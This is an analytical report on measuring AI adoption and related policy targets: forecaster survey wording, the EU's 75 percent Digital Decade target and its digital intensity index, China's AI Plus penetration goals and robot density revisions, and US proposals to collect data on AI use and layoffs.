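The scenarios describe what AI can do and include a warning that regulation or the difficulty of fitting AI into a business could delay its use, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about how quickly it would be adopted. This may be one reason experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. Two economists who agreed on everything else could give different growth forecasts if one expected firms to take five years to adopt such systems and the other expected twenty. A separate question about adoption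 would show how much of the disagreement comes from these assumptions.

### How forecasters deal with changing definitions

One good answer to these problems is to give a range. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the 25th and 75th percentiles for assisted hours in 2030 at 9 and 28.4 percent, a range wide enough to absorb a fairly large change in the survey. But a range helps only if the forecaster considered measurement when choosing it. The standard error in an extrapolation from the BTOS, for example, reflects the number of firms that replied but not the possibility that the question will change.

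Using several indicators is another protection. In the St. Louis Fed's figures, weekly use, assisted hours and time savings all grew by between 38 and 54 percent from 2024 to 2026, so the growth is unlikely to come from the wording of one question. But all three come from the same online survey, so they would share any bias in who answers it. The rise in the BTOS under its new question is more independent evidence, because a different organisation runs that survey with different respondents.

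The meaning of an indicator can also change over time. The expert panel forecasts private investment in AI, and one panellist expected some companies to drop out of the "AI" category as their products became part of ordinary business software. Investment in AI would then seem to slow because the technology had become normal.

Forecasters can also keep a question's wording fixed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale with a maximum of 10. Because the wording and the people were the same, the small rise probably reflects a change of opinion. It can't show whether that opinion is right, since the institute considers the question too subjective to settle.

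Keeping a question the same is harder when someone else runs the survey. The panel also forecast how many American adults will use AI for companionship every day, starting from a poll in which 6 percent said they did. That poll let people decide what companionship meant. The rule for settling the forecast allows polls about "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships", which could easily include people who answered no in the first poll. Experts expect the figure to reach 15 percent in 2030, but some of that rise could come from the broader description.

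A good rule for settling forecasts of the share of firms using AI would specify the exact BTOS question, the weighting, and what to do if the Bureau changes either. The forecaster could settle the forecast using the last result under the old wording, or cancel it if the Bureau publishes no overlapping results. Without such a rule, a forecast made in early 2026 about the share of firms that say they use "artificial intelligence" would already be in dispute, because since October the Bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence".

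## Policy targets that depend on a definition

Governments set numerical targets for adoption, and like forecasts, these need a rule for judging the outcome. The European Union wants 75 percent of firms to use certain digital technologies by 2030. It is close to that target if using any one of the technologies is enough, but far from it if a firm must use AI to count. China planned to double its robot density between 2020 and 2025, and it passed that target on any consistent measure. It also wants AI devices and agents to reach 70 percent "penetration" by 2027, but that target is too vague to check.

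### One technology or three?

In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that 75 percent of enterprises should take up "cloud computing services, big data and Artificial Intelligence" by 2030, which literally means all three. The law the EU adopted in December 2022 requires only "one or more of the following, in line with their business operations", so a firm that keeps its accounts in the cloud and has never used AI counts toward the target.

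The European Commission has not applied this wording consistently. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1353* (2023) set a separate official indicator for each technology and none for the combination. The *DESI 2026 methodological note* (2026) lists a combined indicator with the 75 percent target beside it, but *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), published the same day, also estimates when each technology will reach 75 percent on its own.

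| Test | 2023 | 2025 | Forecast for 2030 | Forecast year for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 54.7% | 63.2% | 71.5% | 2033 |
| AI | 8.1% | 20.0% | 54.3% | 2035 at the earliest |
| Cloud services | 39.0% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 2040 at the earliest |
| Data analytics | 33.3% | 39.9% | 51.9% | 2047 |

In 2025 the EU was exactly on its planned path by the legal test, but when only firms that use AI are counted, it was at about half the planned level of 39.1 percent. More than two thirds of the firms that satisfy the legal test don't use AI. Under the 2021 wording, which required firms to use all three technologies, the rate could not exceed 20 percent, because no more than 20 percent of firms used AI.

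Many people nevertheless treat the target as one for AI alone. The Digital Decade Board's *A common orientation for the Review of the Digital Decade Policy Programme* (2026), an opinion from the member states' representatives, compares an AI adoption rate of 19.9 percent with the 75 percent target. The World Economic Forum (2024) made the same comparison when it reported that only 17 percent of firms would use AI by 2030. These comparisons help judge Europe's progress in AI, but they don't show whether it is meeting the target set in law.

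The forecasts have been unreliable. According to IEU Monitoring, the Commission's 2023 report predicted that 20 percent of firms would use AI by 2030. Adoption reached that level in 2025. Over three years, the forecast for 2030 went from 20 percent to 17 and then to 54. Most of the change reflects real adoption after chatbots became common, since the eighth item on Eurostat's list of AI technologies probably added only one or two percentage points.

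The forecast that the EU will narrowly miss the legal target is also doubtful. The combined rate rose by 4.25 percentage points a year between 2023 and 2025, but the Commission expects it to rise by only about 1.7 points a year through 2030. A straight line through the 2023 and 2025 values reaches 75 percent 2.8 years after 2025. A logistic curve takes 3.2 years with a ceiling of 100 percent and five years with a ceiling of 80 percent. All three projections reach the target by 2030. The Commission's forecast is lower because the Commission assumes that the combined rate will grow at the pace of cloud computing, although AI is growing much faster. Two data points are too few to show which projection is right.

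### Which firms, and which cloud?

The legal target refers to "Union enterprises" of any size. The Eurostat survey that measures it is only required to cover firms with at least ten workers, and countries can choose whether to include smaller ones. Most European businesses have fewer than ten workers. If nine in ten did, and 40 percent of those used one of the technologies, the rate for all firms would be about 42 percent, compared with 63 percent for firms with at least ten workers.

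Leaving out the smallest firms is reasonable because surveying millions of them would be expensive, and a plumber who works alone may have little use for data analytics. The phrase "in line with their business operations" could also be read as exempting such a firm, but the indicator doesn't test whether the technologies suit a firm's business. A firm with no use for any of them therefore counts as a failure, just like one that has fallen behind.

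The definition of cloud computing makes a smaller difference. The official indicator requires at least one of six services, such as accounting software, security software or database hosting, so a firm that pays only for email or file storage doesn't qualify. About 53 percent of firms paid for some cloud service in 2025, and 46.7 percent met the official definition. Counting every firm that paid for a cloud service would raise the combined rate to between 63.2 and 69.5 percent, depending on how many of the extra firms already used AI or data analytics.

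The indicator for data changed more. In 2023 Eurostat and the national offices replaced "big data" with "data analytics", which covers more technologies. The 2023 forecast was that 34 percent of firms would use big data by 2030. Under the new definition, 33 percent already used data analytics in 2023. Comparing the two figures would make it look as if firms had almost reached the 2030 forecast seven years early.

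### The digital intensity index

The same law sets a target for more than 90 percent of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to reach "at least a basic level of digital intensity" by 2030. A firm reaches that level if it meets at least four of 12 criteria. In 2025 it could do so with a website, a social media account, a reasonably fast internet connection and internet-connected computers for more than half its staff. Using AI is another criterion. A firm that buys cloud accounting software meets two criteria, one for buying any cloud service and one for buying more advanced services.

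The 12 criteria change from year to year with the survey questions. Eurostat (2024) warns that the index has fewer than three comparable data points. The Commission used version IV of the index for 2024 and version III for 2023 and 2025. Only four of the 12 criteria in the 2025 index are the same in version IV.

| Survey year | Version | SMEs with basic digital intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Probably IV | 69% |
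| 2023 | III | 57.9% |
| 2024 | IV | 72.9% |
| 2025 | III | 71.4% |

The 2022 figure comes from the Commission's 2023 report. Its version is inferred from a table for Finland in the 2025 report, which shows EU growth of 2.8 percent a year up to 2024. That rate is consistent with a rise from 69 percent in 2022. A copy of the 2025 report is in the document register of Estonia's culture ministry.

SMEs' use of digital technology rose by 13.5 points in two years on version III and by about 4 points on version IV. Reading these figures as one series mixes the two versions and wrongly suggests that use fell in 2023, rose sharply in 2024 and slipped again in 2025.

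The choice of version could determine whether the EU appears likely to meet its target. The Commission extends the version III trend and expects 92 percent of SMEs to qualify by 2030, just above the target. Extending the version IV trend in a straight line gives about 85 percent, below the target. The two trends cover different years, so part of the gap may reflect a real change among firms, especially as their use of AI jumped in 2025. But because the version changes from year to year, the target needs a rule for which one will count in 2030. Version IV or a successor would normally be used then, since 2030 is an even-numbered year.

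The Commission could still change the targets. The law required it to review them by 30 June 2026, but the review is planned for 2027, according to the announcement of the 2026 report reproduced in Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026). The Digital Decade Board wants to extend the programme to at least 2035.

### China's intelligent terminals and agents

China's State Council set the country's AI targets in *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), a policy document on the "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through the economy. In translation, the "application penetration rate" of "new-generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents and the like" should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Terminals here are devices that people use directly, and agents are software that carries out tasks for users.

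The document's examples of terminals are broad. Huanqiu's *重大部署!中国“人工智能+”行动“路线图”来了*, a Chinese news report, lists connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart homes and wearable devices. Zhejiang province's plan covers a broader range that includes drones, medical devices, nanorobots and flying cars, according to China Electronics News (2026).

The target doesn't specify a population, so the seventy percent could be a share of people, households, firms or devices. It is also unclear whether owning a device is enough to count or whether someone has to use its AI functions. The words "and the like" could cover products that are neither terminals nor agents.

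In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 80 own an AI phone or another intelligent terminal, 40 used an agent in the past month, and 35 did both.

| What counts | Rate | Above 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a terminal or using an agent | 85% | Yes |
| Owning a terminal | 80% | Yes |
| Using an agent | 40% | No |
| Owning a terminal and using an agent | 35% | No |

Chinese commentators differ on what the target covers. China Electronics News (2025) applies it to terminals and agents together, while Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University, quoted in Huanqiu, calls it a target for "agents and other applications".

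Ownership of AI devices could reach 70 percent through routine replacement, without anyone choosing to use AI. If every new phone from the start of 2025 counted as an AI phone, and people replaced their phones every four years at a steady rate, about 70 percent of phones would qualify by late 2027.

No official statistic appears to measure the combined rate. Local governments have mostly chosen targets that are easier to count. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）* (2025) sets targets of at least 10 million each for AI computers, AI phones and other AI terminals by 2027. Zhejiang wants its larger companies in the industry to have revenue of more than 500 billion yuan. These figures can show whether the industry is growing, but they don't measure the share of people in China who use AI, because a phone made in Shanghai may be sold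 abroad.

The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) copies the national target of a penetration rate above 90 percent by 2030 without solving the problem of how to define that rate. Coinlive's *China's first agent policy is introduced* reports that a later national policy would require agents to be registered. Registration could eventually produce a count of agents, though not of the people who use them.

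A vague target gives officials and companies a direction while leaving them free to respond to products that don't exist yet. A precise 2025 target for chatbot subscriptions might have looked dated by 2027. But a percentage adds little to a vague target, because the government can later choose a definition under which the target was met.

### Did China double its robot density?

China's "Robot+" plan of January 2023 called for robot density in manufacturing to double between 2020 and 2025. The IFR originally put the 2020 density at 246 robots per 10,000 workers, so the target on that basis was 492. In that original series, density reached 470 in 2023. If it had grown by 17 percent again in 2024, it would have reached about 550 and passed the target a year early.

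After the IFR corrected its workforce data, however, the density was only 166 in 2024 and 193 in 2025. Someone who compared 193 with the original 246 would conclude that density had fallen by 22 percent and that the plan had failed.

The IFR's April 2026 release has no revised figure for 2020, but a rough estimate is possible. China had about 943,000 industrial robots in 2020. If it had 122 million manufacturing workers then, as the revised density implies for 2024, its density was about 77 robots per 10,000 workers. Doubling that gives 155, which China passed in 2024, and the 2025 figure is two and a half times the 2020 estimate.

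The size of China's manufacturing workforce in 2020 is uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Density would have less than doubled by 2025 only if China had fewer than about 98 million manufacturing workers in 2020 and factory employment then increased greatly. The revised data instead imply that employment fell slightly between 2023 and 2024.

China therefore almost certainly met the target. The target was a ratio between two years, so the workforce error largely cancelled out. If the target had been 500 robots per 10,000 workers, China would have seemed close to meeting it in 2023, but only a third of the way there after the correction.

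### American proposals for better numbers

In the United States, the current argument is mostly about what to measure. In a directive attached to the 2026 federal budget, Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) reports that nine senators from both parties then wrote a letter in the spring urging the statistical agencies to collect better data.

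The foundation, a think tank, proposes adding three questions to the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey that asked about computers in 1984. They would cover whether a worker used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether the employer provided it. The CPS is much larger than researchers' own surveys, and it would record AI use alongside the same person's job, hours and pay.

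These questions would share several problems with the computer questions. One person can answer for a whole household, and a husband may know that his wife has a computer at work without knowing whether she uses a chatbot on it. The foundation's introduction to the questions names current products, so it would need updating as new ones appear, which could create breaks in the series. The period covered also differs between surveys. The monthly question covers the past month, the proposed annual supplement asks "Do you use generative AI for your job?" without giving a period, and a version for a long-running study of young people covers the past year. Someone who used a chatbot once last winter would answer no to the monthly question and yes to the youth study's, and could answer either way to the supplement's. Using the same period in all three would be an easy improvement.

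According to Goldschlag, the CPS still had no questions about AI as of mid-2026. The study of young people had a firmer timetable, with a pretest in 2026 and the main survey due to begin in 2027. Two bills in Congress would set up a research hub to coordinate work on AI and employment.

Layoffs due to AI are harder to count because the definition has to include a cause. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require large employers to report these layoffs to the Department of Labor. In June 2026, the foundation still treated mandatory disclosure as one of several options.

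Suppose a company installs a customer-service chatbot and lays off 100 people. Sales have also fallen, so the company would have cut 40 of those jobs anyway. It then leaves 30 vacancies unfilled because the chatbot can do the work. The company could report 100 layoffs related to AI, 60 layoffs caused by AI, or 90 lost jobs if it adds the vacancies to those 60. If it counts only jobs that AI has taken over completely, it might report none. Managers also have a reason to blame AI, since that may sound better to investors than admitting that customers have left.

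A household survey can't identify which job losses AI caused, because workers often don't know why their employer let them go. Goldschlag adds that employers will find this harder to judge the longer they use AI. A company that adopts AI, reorganises its departments and buys new equipment can't easily attribute a later job loss to any one of these changes.

The foundation prefers to collect facts that don't require a judgement about cause. Nearly all employers already send state governments quarterly records of each worker's pay. Adding occupation and hours would show where employment was shrinking and let researchers compare occupations that use AI heavily with others. Employers would have to translate their job titles into official occupation codes, and researchers would still need a sound measure of AI use. But a company can report that it employs 40 fewer customer-service staff more reliably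 than it can report why. A House committee draft recommends common standards for such records, although the states would decide whether to collect them.

### Do simple targets reward shallow use?

An argument for a crude, fixed target is that everyone can see whether it is being met. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, argued that measuring success and failure would help the EU redirect resources towards its 2030 goals. The Digital Decade Board also considers stability and comparability the main purpose of the targets. A more sophisticated measure whose criteria change from year to year, like the digital intensity index, can leave governments unsure whether anything has improved.

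Some evidence suggests that the European targets affect what governments do. The European Commission reports that member states acted on 64 percent of its 186 country recommendations in 2025, although most of those responses were partial. National plans include 199 measures, worth €10.9 billion, to promote AI, cloud computing or data analytics.

It is much less clear whether this made firms adopt AI. The share of EU firms using AI grew about 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of American firms using AI in production grew about 2.7-fold, from 3.7 to 10 percent, without a comparable national target. The surveys differ, but the similar growth suggests that better and cheaper tools mattered more than the target.

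The objection to a yes-or-no target is that it gives governments a reason to help many firms do very little. A ministry gets the same credit for a bakery that tries a chatbot as for a factory that redesigns its production around AI, and it gets no credit for helping a firm that already qualifies. Because a firm needs only one of the listed technologies to count, a country can also meet the target through cloud computing. Only about €1.4 billion of the €10.9 billion is for AI-specific measures.

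Some European adoption looks shallow. The Commission cites an OECD study in which the share of manufacturers using AI rose from 7 percent in 2021 to 11 percent in 2024, mostly for language and administrative tasks rather than production. This is consistent with the objection, but it doesn't show that the target was responsible, since American firms also report little AI use in production.

Other figures suggest the opposite. Qualifying firms used an average of about 1.5 of the three technologies (AI, cloud computing and data analytics) in 2023 and 1.7 in 2025, calculated by dividing the sum of the three rates by the combined rate. The Commission also writes that most firms still use basic cloud services, but 41 percent of all firms, or roughly three quarters of those that pay for cloud services, buy at least one sophisticated service. The number of technologies is only a rough guide to depth,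 since a firm can use all three badly, but firms have not simply adopted one technology and stopped there.

The Digital Decade Board suggests looking at how well firms integrate these technologies, and proposes that companies assess their own ability to use the cloud. This would measure something closer to what governments care about, but a confident company in one country could easily rate itself above a more capable one elsewhere. An easier change would be to keep the 75 percent target and also publish the shares of firms that use two of the technologies and all three. Firms already answer the necessary questions. National statistical offices would have to calculate the shares, because they send Eurostat only totals, but they already do the same for the combined indicator.
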